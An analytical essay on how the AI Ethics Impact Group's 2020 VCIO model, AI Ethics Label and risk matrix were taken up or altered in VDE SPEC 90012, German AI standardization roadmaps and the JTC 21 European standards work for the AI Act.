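# The AI Ethics Impact Group's influence on German and European AI standards

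## What did the AI Ethics Impact Group propose?

The AI Ethics Impact Group was an interdisciplinary group of German engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. In April 2020 it proposed a method for grading AI systems on ethical values, and a label that would show buyers the grades, like the EU's energy efficiency label. VDE, Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, led the group with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that works as a think tank. VDE also helps to write German and European technical standards, and the EU later gave standards a large role in its AI Act. The proposal could therefore plausibly have influenced documents that matter legally. It is harder to tell whether it did, because a later document may resemble the group's work for different reasons. Its writers may have adopted the group's text or method,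 the same people may have worked on both, or many people may only have been working on the same problem at the time.

The AI Ethics Impact Group formed in 2019, according to its home page. Accounts of who started it differ slightly. The Bertelsmann Stiftung writes in *From principles to practice*, a summary for the public, that it created the group in cooperation with VDE. The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), which supplied two of the authors, names VDE as the initiator. According to HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, VDE wanted a standardised way of evaluating AI applications from the outset. The other members came from universities and institutes in Kaiserslautern, Karlsruhe, Tübingen and Darmstadt and from the think tank iRights.Lab.

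Sebastian Hallensleben, who was responsible for AI at VDE, led the project. He also convened the AI Focus Group of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, and a group on AI ethics at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Through him, the group was connected to the standards committees before it published anything.

The AI Ethics Impact Group set out to make it possible to check whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Its report *From Principles to Practice* (2020), written by seventeen authors, puts the number of published AI ethics guidelines at well over a hundred. Nearly all of them list the same values, such as privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, but almost none specify what a developer should build or what an inspector should look for. The Bertelsmann Stiftung knew this difficulty from its own work. In April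 2019 it had published the Algo.Rules, nine principles for designing algorithmic systems, and a year later it still had to get organisations to apply them.

The group wanted to examine the AI system as well as the process around it. Andreas Kaminski, the philosopher who headed the HLRS contingent, told HLRS that the group had rejected programming ethical rules into the algorithm itself, because that would need an international consensus that nobody could expect. It had also rejected relying on ethics boards inside companies, which could soon become a formality. According to the report, a scheme that looks only at a company's procedures may likewise invite "fig leaf behaviour", above all from large firms with well-staffed compliance departments.

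### The VCIO model

The method centres on four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). A value is a general ethical concern. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. People can seldom observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use an indicator, usually a question, as a sign of whether it does. The observable is the graded answer to that question.

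In one example from the report, the value is transparency, and one of its criteria is disclosure of the origin of data sets. One indicator for that criterion is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The best answer is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control. Logging through an intermediary, such as the data supplier, ranks in the middle. The worst answer is that there is no logging and nobody controls or documents the data.

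In the report's example, transparency has three criteria and twelve indicators. They cover both the technology, such as whether outsiders can inspect the model closely enough to find its weaknesses, and the organisation, such as whether an authority exists to settle disputes about transparency. The group broke down justice and accountability in the same way, and its treatment of justice includes the working conditions of the people who label training data.

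The group holds that each step down the scheme takes a new normative decision, which the people involved have to argue for. In its view, experts cannot derive these steps from a value that a committee has agreed on. Its example comes from Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology at Darmstadt and one of the authors. Suppose everyone around a lake wants good water quality. People who drink the water will judge its quality by its fitness for drinking, while those who fish will judge it by what it does for the food chain of the fish. Both sides can accept the phosphate level as an indicator, but a lower level is better for the drinking water than for the fish population, so the two sides will judge the same reading differently.

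In this example, the parties agree on the value and could agree on the measurement, but they still disagree about the result, and further chemical analysis will not settle the disagreement. This explains why the group looked to standards committees, where interested parties negotiate, to finish the work.

However, a label with a single letter for water quality would hide whose criterion was chosen. The group proposes resolving conflicts by ranking the competing values. Either regulators rank them for each field of application, in negotiation with the people affected, or users rank them by their own preferences. This suits a conflict between two values, such as privacy and transparency, because the label shows a letter for each. It helps less with a conflict between criteria for the same value, as at the lake, because somebody has already chosen a criterion by the time the letter appears.

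### The label and the combining of grades

The AI Ethics Label would show one grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The group selected these values after a meta-analysis of existing publications. It settled on five to seven levels, with A to G as the full scale, so that the grades would reflect the differences among the observables but a buyer could still take them in at a glance. An A stands for complete or nearly complete fulfilment. When the European Commission mentioned labelling in its February 2020 white paper on AI, the group warned that the wording could allow simple quality marks that a product either has or lacks, which it considered inadequate.

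The report compares two ways of combining a dozen answers about transparency into one letter grade. The first is averaging, as with school marks, where a D in one mathematics test and a B in another make a C. The second is setting minimum requirements, as with water quality ratings, where too much phosphate lowers the overall rating whatever the salt level is. If each answer translated directly into a letter, a system with an A for how well its data is documented and a D for how well it is explained to the people it affects would fall between B and C under averaging, but would get a D under minimum requirements.

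The group recommended the minimum-requirements rule. It regarded all the indicators as equally important and as necessary conditions of an ethical system, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. It also pointed out that the indicators depend on each other. For example, checking a system for bias has no effect if the developer then does nothing about the bias.

The bias example is persuasive for steps that only work together. It is less clear that all twelve transparency indicators are like that, and the report is not quite consistent on this point. In a note to the transparency table, the group suggests that a model already widely used and well tested might not need additional testing, which would let one indicator compensate for another. Elsewhere the group allows that indicators may amplify one another, compensate for one another or have "killer" effects, but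 it doesn't explain how this fits with a rule against offsetting.

The one drawback the group admitted was that a provider whose system has a B for a value gains nothing visible by improving a single indicator, because the letter stays the same. It suggested adding a plus sign for systems with a certain number of better answers. The group left open how to set the thresholds. A committee could assign a letter to every observable and build upwards, or start with the letters and decide which answers each requires. Either way, the group expected long negotiations with everyone concerned.

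### The risk matrix

The label describes a system regardless of how it is used. Software that estimates whether a convicted person will offend again gets the same letters whether a court uses it in a parole hearing or a prison service uses it to plan reintegration after release. The group used a separate risk matrix to determine how good the letters need to be for a given use.

Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, computer scientists at Kaiserslautern, had already designed the matrix for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig, 2019) placed each use of an algorithmic decision system on two axes: the harm that wrong decisions could do to individuals and to society, and the possibility of a second assessment, for instance from a competing provider or from a human official on appeal. Krafft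 also co-wrote the 2020 report, which credits the matrix to the earlier study.

The group kept the harm axis and widened the other axis into "dependence on the decision". Dependence is lower where the machine's output passes through a human before it takes effect, where people can switch to another system or avoid such systems, and where they can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time. For harm, an assessor considers the effect on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the effect on society as a whole. The group refused to compute harm as damage multiplied by probability, arguing that this would equate leaving the house without an umbrella before a storm with a nuclear accident.

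The position on the two axes puts a use into one of five classes:

| Class | What the group recommended |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating; a check after the fact in doubtful cases |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system as a black box, and an explanation of its place in the decision process |
| 2 | Full disclosure of input data to an audience that the regulator chooses, and verifiable information on quality |
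| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to verification by at least a panel of experts |
| 4 | No AI system |

The group expected most systems to fall into class 0. The same recommendation algorithm can fall almost anywhere on the matrix depending on its use, near the bottom of the scale when it picks clothing advertisements and near the top when it governs access to medicines or therapies. The report gives autonomous weapons as its example of class 4. The group was stricter about this class than its source, Krafft and Zweig, who would still have permitted a class 4 system with a provable and sufficiently large overall benefit.

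A regulator could combine the label and the matrix in a single rule. In the report's example, a system for class 2 uses must achieve at least a B on all values. A regulator could also set different minimums for different values, or for fields such as medicine and mobility. Manufacturers would then decide which classes to aim for, and purchasing departments could filter catalogues by grade. Combined with the minimum-requirements rule, such a regulation could be severe, because one poor answer lowers the grade for a value, and one low grade excludes the system from a whole class of uses. How severe it would be in practice depends on thresholds that the group did not set.

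A system's class also depends on who draws the lines between the classes. Krafft and Zweig conceded that people with different standpoints will place the same system differently. For example, they put China's planned citizen score in the worst corner of the matrix, but thought the Chinese government would place it much closer to harmless. They proposed a workshop where all the important parties would try to agree on a system's position. The group left the decision to regulators and recommended that they have scientific support in making it.

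The group also used the matrix to criticize the Commission's white paper, which divided AI applications into high-risk ones and the rest. It called this an oversimplification and asked for four or five levels. Hallensleben told HLRS that the group had timed its work to finish during the consultation on the white paper, after several months of talks with the Commission's leading AI staff. This is good evidence that the group had access to the Commission, but it doesn't show that the Commission adopted any of its proposals.

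### What remained to be done

The group described its VCIO tables as neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct use. The tables covered three of the six values. The other three, privacy, reliability and environmental sustainability, each had about a page of discussion but no table of indicators. The Bertelsmann Stiftung added that nobody had yet tested the label, the model or the matrix in practice.

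In a footnote, the group addresses who would award the grades. Its first hypothesis was that grades A to D would require an independent assessment, while manufacturers could simply declare grades E to G themselves. Under the class 2 example, every system on the market would therefore need an outside assessor. The report does not discuss who would do this work or pay for it.

The AI Ethics Impact Group asked European standardisation committees to refine and complete the VCIO descriptions, and let them change which values were included and what they were called. It wanted the Commission to support that work and meanwhile prepare legislation giving the framework a status similar to the energy efficiency label's. According to the report, some standards committees had already discussed elements of the labelling approach and received them "broadly favourably". The report does not name these committees,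 and Hallensleben chaired two of the bodies it lists as active in the field, so the remark is weak evidence of outside support.

### From specification to harmonised standard

Documents commonly called "standards" differ greatly in authority. A VDE SPEC, such as the later VDE SPEC 90012, is a consortium's specification. Under the rules in VDE (2020), a project group of at least three independent partners writes it, not necessarily with all interested parties. It is expressly not a standard, though it can be the basis for proposing one. VDE says the process usually takes two to three months.

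A national standards roadmap is a non-binding document that sets out which standards a country needs. DIN and DKE began one for AI with Germany's economics ministry in October 2019, according to DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019). DIN is Germany's national standards body, and DKE is the electrotechnical commission that DIN runs jointly with VDE.

A European standard is one that CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI has adopted. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), it becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission requested it for applying EU harmonisation legislation. National bodies must then withdraw conflicting national standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards work for the AI Act.

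Even a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a product that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, public authorities then have to prove that the product does not conform. Following a VDE SPEC or a roadmap gives a manufacturer no such presumption.

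## How did German standards documents take up the proposal?

VDE itself took up the proposal most fully. In April 2022 it published VDE SPEC 90012, which completes the group's unfinished tables but combines the grades in a way the group had advised against. DIN and DKE had already cited the 2020 report in their first AI standardization roadmap, published in November 2020. They treated the VCIO model as one possible method and used the risk matrix more than the label.

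### What VDE SPEC 90012 took over

The specification *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) introduces the VCIO model by quoting most of a page from the group's 2020 report. But the quoted passage calls a value a "general trustworthiness concern", where the group had called it an ethical concern, and the specification's title mentions trustworthiness but not ethics.

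Some of the group's questions also reappear. The transparency table includes "Is the data's origin documented?" in the same words as in 2020, but the best answer has changed from comprehensive logging with version control to a structured datasheet recording who collected the data, by what method and how they handled it. Logging with version control is now in the accountability table. The working conditions of people who label training data are also still included.

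The group had not made tables for privacy, reliability or environmental sustainability. Hauschke and Hildebrandt supply indicators for all three, and their full scheme has 15 criteria and 53 indicators. The answers vary a good deal in precision. Two inspectors would probably agree on the grade for the energy supply of the data centres used in development, where less than 20% renewable energy means a G and a B requires at least 99%. They could easily disagree about robustness in changing environments, where an A requires a system that can "gracefully" track changes and adapt to them, and the B is a looser version of the A.

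Seven of the specification's 22 named contributors had also co-written the 2020 report: Hallensleben (who led this project too), Andreas Hauschke, Paul Grünke, Thilo Hagendorff, Christoph Hubig, Wulf Loh and Michael Puntschuh. Half of the 22 came from five companies: BASF, Siemens, SAP, Bosch and the testing firm TÜV SÜD. Christoph Peylo of Bosch initiated the project with Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum. No one on the list came from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, which had led the group with VDE.

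Since VDE and Hallensleben were behind both documents, the continuity mainly shows that VDE stood by its own idea. The companies' involvement is better evidence of outside interest because none of them had belonged to the group, though helping to write a specification does not commit a company to using it.

### What changed

The proposal's six values became five. Justice is now called fairness, and environmental sustainability, previously a separate value, is one of three criteria for fairness, alongside fairness during development and conditions in the supply chain. A buyer who cares about energy use can therefore no longer read it off the label, because the single letter for fairness also covers bias and child labour.

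Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave out the risk matrix and describe a product's grades independently of the risk it poses. They set no minimum levels but allow companies, users or governments to set their own. Hallensleben's reason, according to *Trust in AI* (Strehlitz 2022), an article for VDE's own magazine, is that the fairness or transparency a system needs depends on the application and on political decisions. Lawmakers could still require a certain level for a certain purpose.

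This is not a complete break with 2020, when the group also left the required grades to regulators. But the group had then given regulators a matrix for deciding how much to demand, and the specification contains no replacement for it. A credit company can learn from the specification that a system has a D for transparency, but not whether a D is good enough for deciding on loans. Krafft, one of the matrix's two designers, is not on the project list, though nothing in the specification connects this with the matrix's omission.

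The specification also has no rule on who awards the grades, although in 2020 the group had suggested independent assessment for the better grades.

The EU influenced VDE's terminology: VDE SPEC 90012 uses the definition of an AI system from the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The consortium wanted its description to help companies show that they comply with the act, but VDE SPEC 90012 has no legal standing that would make this possible. Its text repeatedly calls the document a "standard", although it is not one under VDE's own rules.

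### How the scoring works

An assessor first picks the observable that fits the system for each indicator. The letters A to G count as 0 to 6, so a low score is good. Where a system has several parts, such as two data sets, the worst part decides the answer. The assessor leaves out certain indicators if they do not apply, for example those on handing over control to a human operator when the system has no such operator. The grade for each criterion then follows in three steps:

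1. The assessor checks the negative anchor indicators, which stand for necessary conditions. If one has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation ends. If it has an F or better, it counts like any other indicator.
2. The assessor checks the positive anchor indicators, which stand for sufficient conditions. If one has an A, the whole criterion gets an A.
3. If no anchor has settled the matter, the assessor averages the scores, rounds the result to a whole number and translates it back into a letter.

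The grade for a value is the rounded average of its criteria. All criteria count equally, and there are no anchors at this level.

The rounding rule is slightly unclear. Hauschke and Hildebrandt call the result a "rounded average" but also tell the assessor to round to "the next integer". Their example, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both ordinary rounding and always rounding up. Grades of A, A, A and B average 0.25, which would give an A with ordinary rounding and a B with always rounding up.

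The calculations below apply the rules to invented grades and do not come from the specification. Both readings of the rounding rule give the same letters. The last column shows the result if the worst grade decided, as under a strict minimum-requirements rule.

| Invented case | Grades | Average | VDE SPEC 90012 | Worst grade decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion with four indicators and no decisive anchor | A, A, A, D | 0.75 | B | D |
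| Transparency: documentation of data sets fails, the other three criteria are perfect | G, A, A, A | 1.5 | C | G |
| Privacy: the organisation does not comply with EU data protection law, the other two criteria are perfect | G, A, A | 2 | C | G |
| Fairness: fairness during development fails, the other two criteria are perfect | G, A, A | 2 | C | G |

Privacy is the most awkward case. The only indicator for the first privacy criterion is whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, answered yes or no. An organisation that answers no can still get a C for privacy if it does well on the other two criteria.

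In the fairness case, a developer who has neither defined fairness nor looked for bias in the data gets a C because the supply chain is well monitored and the electricity is clean. This is possible only because environmental sustainability is now a criterion for fairness rather than a separate value, and the worst grade among the criteria no longer determines the fairness grade.

### Why average, and what do the anchors restore?

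The 2020 report recommended the minimum-requirements rule because the group considered all indicators equally important and necessary. Hauschke and Hildebrandt do not discuss that recommendation. Their only stated reason for averaging is that the criteria "all have the same significance", and they give it only for the step from criteria to values.

This reason is weak, because the group had started from much the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. Equal significance is a reason to give the criteria equal weight, but it doesn't determine whether a good result on one may make up for a bad result on another. A bicycle's two brakes may be equally important, and so may its brakes and steering, but one brake can stand in for the other, while the brakes can't stand in for the steering.

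A better argument for averaging, which the specification does not make, is that every improvement changes the score, even if the letter grade stays the same for a while. The group had admitted that its own rule, by contrast, gave little reward for single improvements. Averaging also gives most products better grades, which might appeal to companies that would have to print them. No document shows that the consortium's industrial members asked for the change.

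Negative anchors would restore part of the old rule, since a G on such an indicator cannot be offset within its criterion. They resemble the "killer" effects that the group mentioned in 2020 but did not work out. However, this version marks no negative anchors. Hauschke and Hildebrandt explain that their tables mark which indicators are anchors, but only one of the 53 indicators is marked, a positive anchor concerning the anonymity of the data. If a provider can justify the statement that the data set contains no personal data, the whole criterion on protecting personal data gets an A, whatever the provider has done to prevent attackers from extracting data. This exception favours the provider, but it is reasonable because there would be no personal data to extract.

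Adding negative anchors later would help only to a limited extent, because an anchor affects only the grade for its criterion, which is then averaged with the others. If one criterion under a value gets a G and the rest get an A, the value still gets a C when it has three or four criteria, as four of the five values do. Reliability, which has only two, averages 3 and gets a D. A complete failure on one criterion can therefore never by itself push a value below D, however many anchors are added. A C for privacy could mean that a product is middling on every criterion or that it is excellent on all but one, which it fails completely. A buyer would need to see the criterion grades to tell the two apart.

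The old rule remains only in the treatment of systems with several parts. A well-documented data set cannot make up for a badly documented one, but good documentation of the AI model can make up for both.

### The roadmap of 2020

About 300 experts from industry, science, public bodies and civil society worked for a year on DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In discussing ethics, one of its seven main topics, they cite the AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 report and describe the VCIO model, under its German acronym WKIO, as one possible way to make values checkable.

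The model also appears in the chapter's list of standardization needs. The experts identified more than 70 needs, eight of them in the ethics chapter, including the need for ways to measure ethical values. They call the VCIO model promising but say the practical application of such approaches is "still in its infancy". They suggest that standards could help put the theory into practice in dialogue with companies. VDE SPEC 90012 seems to respond to this need, and three of its contributors had worked on the roadmap, Peylo and Jens Lachenmaier as authors and Hagendorff as a further member of the working groups. However, Hauschke and Hildebrandt do not cite the roadmap, so the shared contributors are the only link the documents show.

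In the chapter on certification, DIN and DKE call the label a "seal of approval" and an interesting approach. "Seal of approval" suggests the kind of simple quality mark that the group had considered inadequate.

The certification chapter also contains a more serious obstacle to the label. It separates technical tests, such as measuring how accurately a system classifies, from judgements about whether the system is good enough for a use or meets ethical requirements. DIN and DKE expected standards to deal mainly with the tests and thought the judgements were often a matter for regulation or public debate. The VCIO model is designed to combine the two, since it requires a normative decision at every step.

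DIN and DKE also disagreed with the proposal about values. They advised against defining a single set of values for all AI applications, since the relationships between values differ from field to field. The AI Ethics Label would have graded every system on the same six values, though the required grades could differ by field.

DIN and DKE were much more receptive to the risk matrix. They devote several pages of the roadmap to it, reproduce its five classes, numbered 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, and agree with the group that the Commission's division into high-risk applications and the rest is too crude. They credit the matrix to Krafft and Zweig's 2019 study, but cite the 2020 report for the factors that make people dependent on a decision and repeat its comparison between a forgotten umbrella and a nuclear accident. Krafft is also one of the roadmap's authors, while Hallensleben is not listed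 as an author or as a further member of its working groups.

A related idea is among the roadmap's five main recommendations. DIN and DKE called for a quick initial check of whether an AI system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values, so that developers of harmless systems would face no further ethical requirements. The group deserves little of the credit for this, because the matrix was older than the 2020 report and the roadmap also draws on a similar scheme of risk levels from the German government's Data Ethics Commission.

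The main recommendation on certification was a national programme called "Trusted AI", which was to develop reproducible tests for properties such as reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety. These four properties are closer to traditional product testing than justice or accountability are. Three other recommendations concerned data exchange between AI systems, a basic security standard and the study of practical use cases. None of the five recommendations called for a graded label or the VCIO model.

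In the ethics chapter, DIN and DKE also state that a low risk to one value must not cancel out a high risk to another, and that a system should be inadmissible if even one risk exceeds a certain limit. This resembles the group's minimum-requirements rule, but that rule applied to the indicators for a single value, not across values. The passage does not cite the group for this principle, so the similarity does not show that the group influenced it. VDE SPEC 90012 mostly follows the principle, because it gives each value its own letter rating. The exception is environmental sustainability, which the group had treated as a separate value but which can now offset failures in fairness.

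### The roadmap of 2022

Work on the second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) began in January 2022, three months before VDE published its specification, and more than 570 experts took part. The new edition moves ethics from its main topics to its basic topics, which also include terminology and classification. It adds chapters on financial services, energy and the environment, and how people and organisations work with AI.

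The first of the six main recommendations is to develop, test and standardise a certification programme for trustworthy AI that would apply across all industries. The other five concern:

- data infrastructure and data quality
- the role of humans throughout a system's life
- medical systems that continue to learn
- AI in mobility
- data standards and modelling techniques for efficient and sustainable systems

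Certification had thus moved to the top of the list. Like the label, it is meant to let outsiders judge whether they can trust a system. But a certificate normally confirms that a product meets fixed requirements, and VDE SPEC 90012 avoids setting them. DIN and DKE present these recommendations in the roadmap's foreword and summary, which mention neither the VCIO model nor the specification, then eight months old. The recommendations are therefore not evidence that the group influenced the programme.

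Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, used the phrase "seal of approval" in his greeting to readers of the second edition to describe the slogan "AI Made in Germany", which he hoped would become a globally recognised sign of trustworthy technology. He expected the requirements to come from the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, and the technical details from European standards.

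## Did the proposal reach the European standards for the AI Act?

No public document shows that the European standards for the AI Act use the VCIO model or letter grades. However, in October 2022, two Austrian experts who followed the work of JTC 21 counted VDE SPEC 90012 among the committee's sources. At about that time, JTC 21 was considering a proposal with a structure much like the VCIO model's, but little of that structure appears in descriptions of the later project. The clearest connection between the German proposal and the European committee is Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the proposal and chairs JTC 21.

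### What could Hallensleben decide?

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021. Hallensleben chaired it while he was VDE's head of digitalisation and AI, a post he still held in June 2024, when he gave the talk *Europäischer Ansatz für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hallensleben 2024). By 2025 he had become Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. CEN-CENELEC (2026) still named him as chair of JTC 21 in an August 2026 notice about his keynote speech at an AI conference in Shanghai.

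A chair has little direct power over what a standard requires. According to Hallensleben's *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025), the national standards bodies of about 25 countries make the decisions. Experts usually propose new projects through their national committees, and work on a draft continues until support is nearly unanimous. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) asks committee officers to be impartial, seek consensus and make sure that everyone is heard, including people working in a foreign language. Pushing through his own employer's specification would violate these expectations, but a chair could still make sure that the committee knew about it.

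In *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben 2023), a lecture at HLRS, Hallensleben described standardisation as building consensus among everyone concerned and then writing it down in a usable form. A standard supplies the measurements, and a label shows buyers the result. He again called the acceptable level for a given use "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, writes that standardisation is not democratic and draws its legitimacy from consensus and from including all affected groups. He adds that, in practice, large companies employ full-time standards experts, while people from universities and civil society fit the work in around other duties and may struggle to pay for travel.

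Euronews (2025) quotes him on another weakness, which is that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, making outcomes harder to enforce. A company can earn the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, by following the processes in harmonised standards, but he said this would not guarantee that its AI system is unbiased. The AI Ethics Label was supposed to inform buyers about such outcomes, so its main advocate did not expect his own committee's standards to serve the same purpose.

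At Resaro, Hallensleben has returned to measuring products. *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (Hallensleben, 2025) presents open-source quality metrics for particular tasks, meant to help a company compare systems and decide when one is "good enough" to use. He calls them a first step towards standards, but the presentation does not mention the VCIO model.

### Which documents connect the proposal with JTC 21?

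In his 2023 lecture, Hallensleben traced the AI Ethics Impact Group's influence back to before JTC 21 existed. He linked the group to two reports: the October 2020 road map of the CEN-CENELEC AI Focus Group and the July 2021 final report of SEG 10, the IEC's group on AI ethics. He cited no passage that either report took from the group, so his own statement is the only evidence for the claim.

Both bodies are part of JTC 21's history. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, CEN and CENELEC founded the committee partly on the road map's recommendations. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) describes the new committee as supporting SEG 10's activities. The group's ideas could therefore have reached JTC 21 if the two reports contained them.

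VDE made a stronger claim in October 2022, when it announced plans for a joint label with the French research consortium Confiance.ai. It wrote that the German work was "currently feeding into European AI standardization" and giving direction to future harmonised standards. VDE had an interest in saying so, but there is some support from outside Germany. *Internationale AI Standardisierung* (Paul and Wazir 2022), published the same month, lists three European or national initiatives that were contributing to JTC 21: VDE SPEC 90012, Confiance.ai, and work by Germany's metrology institute on AI in medicine. Martina Paul chaired the Austrian committee that follows JTC 21, and Rania Wazir was a member. Their list is good evidence that people around JTC 21 regarded the specification as an input, though it doesn't identify a project that used it.

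JTC 21 was also willing to use such material. It wanted to finish its standards in two years instead of the usual three to five, and CEN-CENELEC's presentation *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) mentions "open consortial specifications" as material it could build on. VDE SPEC 90012 fits that description, but the presentation does not name it.

The project that the specification is most likely to have influenced is called "AI trustworthiness characterisation", a phrase that also ends the specification's title. The British standards body BSI put the proposal for the project out for comment as *NWIP trustworthiness characterisation* (NWIP stands for "new work item proposal"). The proposal refers to a July 2022 draft of the AI Act. The table compares the proposal with the specification and with a later JTC 21 project, the "AI trustworthiness framework".

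| | VDE SPEC 90012 | Characterisation proposal | Framework project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Values, criteria, indicators, observables | Characteristics, criteria, observables | High-level requirements, with a method for adapting them to a sector or use |
| Meaning of "observable" | A graded answer to a question | A means of assessing a criterion, with references to existing standards | Term not used in the project description |
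| Choice of criteria | The same for every system | The user selects those that fit the context and justifies the selection | No list of criteria in the project description |
| Organisations and processes | Included | Left out unless they matter for measuring a product's trustworthiness | Not specified |
| Grades | A to G | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The proposal resembles the VCIO model closely enough to make borrowing plausible. Both use "observable" for their lowest level, which is not an obvious choice of word. But the proposal gives the word a different meaning and leaves out the indicators and grades that made the VCIO model usable for a label. BSI's page does not name the proposer, refers to related initiatives without listing them, and mentions neither VDE nor the VCIO model. Confiance.ai, which was on the same Austrian list, is another possible source.

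### What became of the trustworthiness project?

The July 2023 edition of *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the characterisation project. The April 2024 edition omits it and includes the "AI trustworthiness framework". BSI's *Activation of PWI AI trustworthiness framework* describes the framework as a preliminary work item that JTC 21 was about to activate, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its number as JT021008 and its starting date as 9 April 2024. None of these documents states that the framework replaced the characterisation project.

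CEN's project numbers suggest that it did. The framework is number 76986, and number 76987 is a checklist for AI risk management that was already on the July 2023 list. If CEN assigns these numbers in order, the framework's entry also existed by then, probably under the older title. This is not conclusive, because the list named only six of the committee's 15 projects, and the framework could have been one of the other nine.

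The content changed along with the title. The framework was to contain terminology, general requirements for trustworthy AI systems and a way of adapting them to particular sectors. A contributor to the November 2024 working draft described the framework in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) as an entry point to other standards, which would give the details on matters such as accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that supports experts who work on standards. The framework would have left most of the detail to other documents, unlike the VCIO model, which leads from a value down to a graded answer within one document.

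JTC 21 declined to develop its trustworthiness framework jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). European experts wrote the text instead, which left room for ideas from VDE SPEC 90012 but also for many others.

JTC 21 then divided the framework into parts. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* explains that the framework had to cover five of the ten subjects on which the Commission had requested standards: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In May 2025 DIN recorded a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the draft, numbered prEN 18229, had three parts: Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part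 3 on human oversight.

Part 1 still has the project number 76986. If the framework grew out of the characterisation project, a plan to describe the trustworthiness of AI as a whole has become a standard on keeping records.

These subjects came from the Commission's request rather than VDE's list of values. Of the specification's five values, only transparency is also the title of a part of prEN 18229. The published descriptions of the three parts and of the undivided framework mention neither the VCIO model nor grades. The descriptions are short, so a table or annex could still contain something from the specification. For Part 2, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a French convenor, Patrick Bezombes, and an Italian chair, Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi. Bezombes was also JTC 21's vice-chair in 2024.

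### Why grades fit badly into a harmonised standard

VDE SPEC 90012 only requires the assessor to describe a system in a certain way, so a system rated G for transparency can follow it as well as one rated A. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the product meets the act's requirements, so the standard must contain requirements that a product either meets or fails. A seven-level scale can provide these only once someone decides which levels are good enough.

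The European Commission uses a checklist to decide whether a standard can have this legal effect. The requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible and allow objective verification. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Some of the specification's indicators, such as the share of renewable energy in a data centre, could probably pass. The robustness grade for systems that adapt "gracefully" probably could not, and the many questions about a company's organisation would also be hard to reconcile with the checklist.

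The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way of meeting the act's rules on quality management, because the standard's understanding of risk and overall objective differed from the act's. It would probably not have accepted a consortium's specification unchanged either.

JTC 21 could have kept the German scale and set a minimum, for example a C on every transparency indicator. This would have been close to the group's 2020 idea, in which regulators required certain grades for certain classes of use. But JTC 21 would have had to set the minimum itself, which Hallensleben regarded as a political decision.

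Standards committees can't avoid such decisions entirely. Paul and Wazir pointed out that the draft AI Act used the word "accuracy" 13 times without defining it. One common definition is the share of cases that a system classifies correctly. If a disease affects 0.01% of people, a diagnostic system that declares everyone healthy would be useless but 99.99% accurate by this definition. Whoever chooses the measure therefore influences which systems pass. The AI Ethics Impact Group had made the same point about criteria and indicators in 2020, though Paul and Wazir do not cite it.

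### Where do the specification and the AI Act agree?

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares the meaning of transparency in seven documents, including the AI Act, VDE SPEC 90012, guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI, and standards from ISO and the engineering association IEEE. The study grew out of the working groups for the German standardization roadmap, which helps explain why it included the VDE specification, which came from a German consortium. The researchers judged whether each document clearly adopted, did not adopt or was unclear about each of 24 criteria.

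The act and the specification both call for explanations of individual outputs, require transparency during development and operation, and aim to make people aware when they are dealing with AI. They are the only two of the seven that specifically address transparency towards regulators and public authorities.

The differences matter more for the label. Genovesi and colleagues found no clear definition of transparency in VDE SPEC 90012, and it is the only one of the documents that does not clearly treat a system's intended purpose as something to disclose. The AI Act depends heavily on intended purpose, because the same technology can be high-risk in one use and almost unregulated in another. The specification's grades do not depend on how a system is used, so a company with a good grade would still have to work out what the act requires of it. The act also covers general-purpose models that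 other companies build into their products. The specification was published before ChatGPT and does not address this situation.

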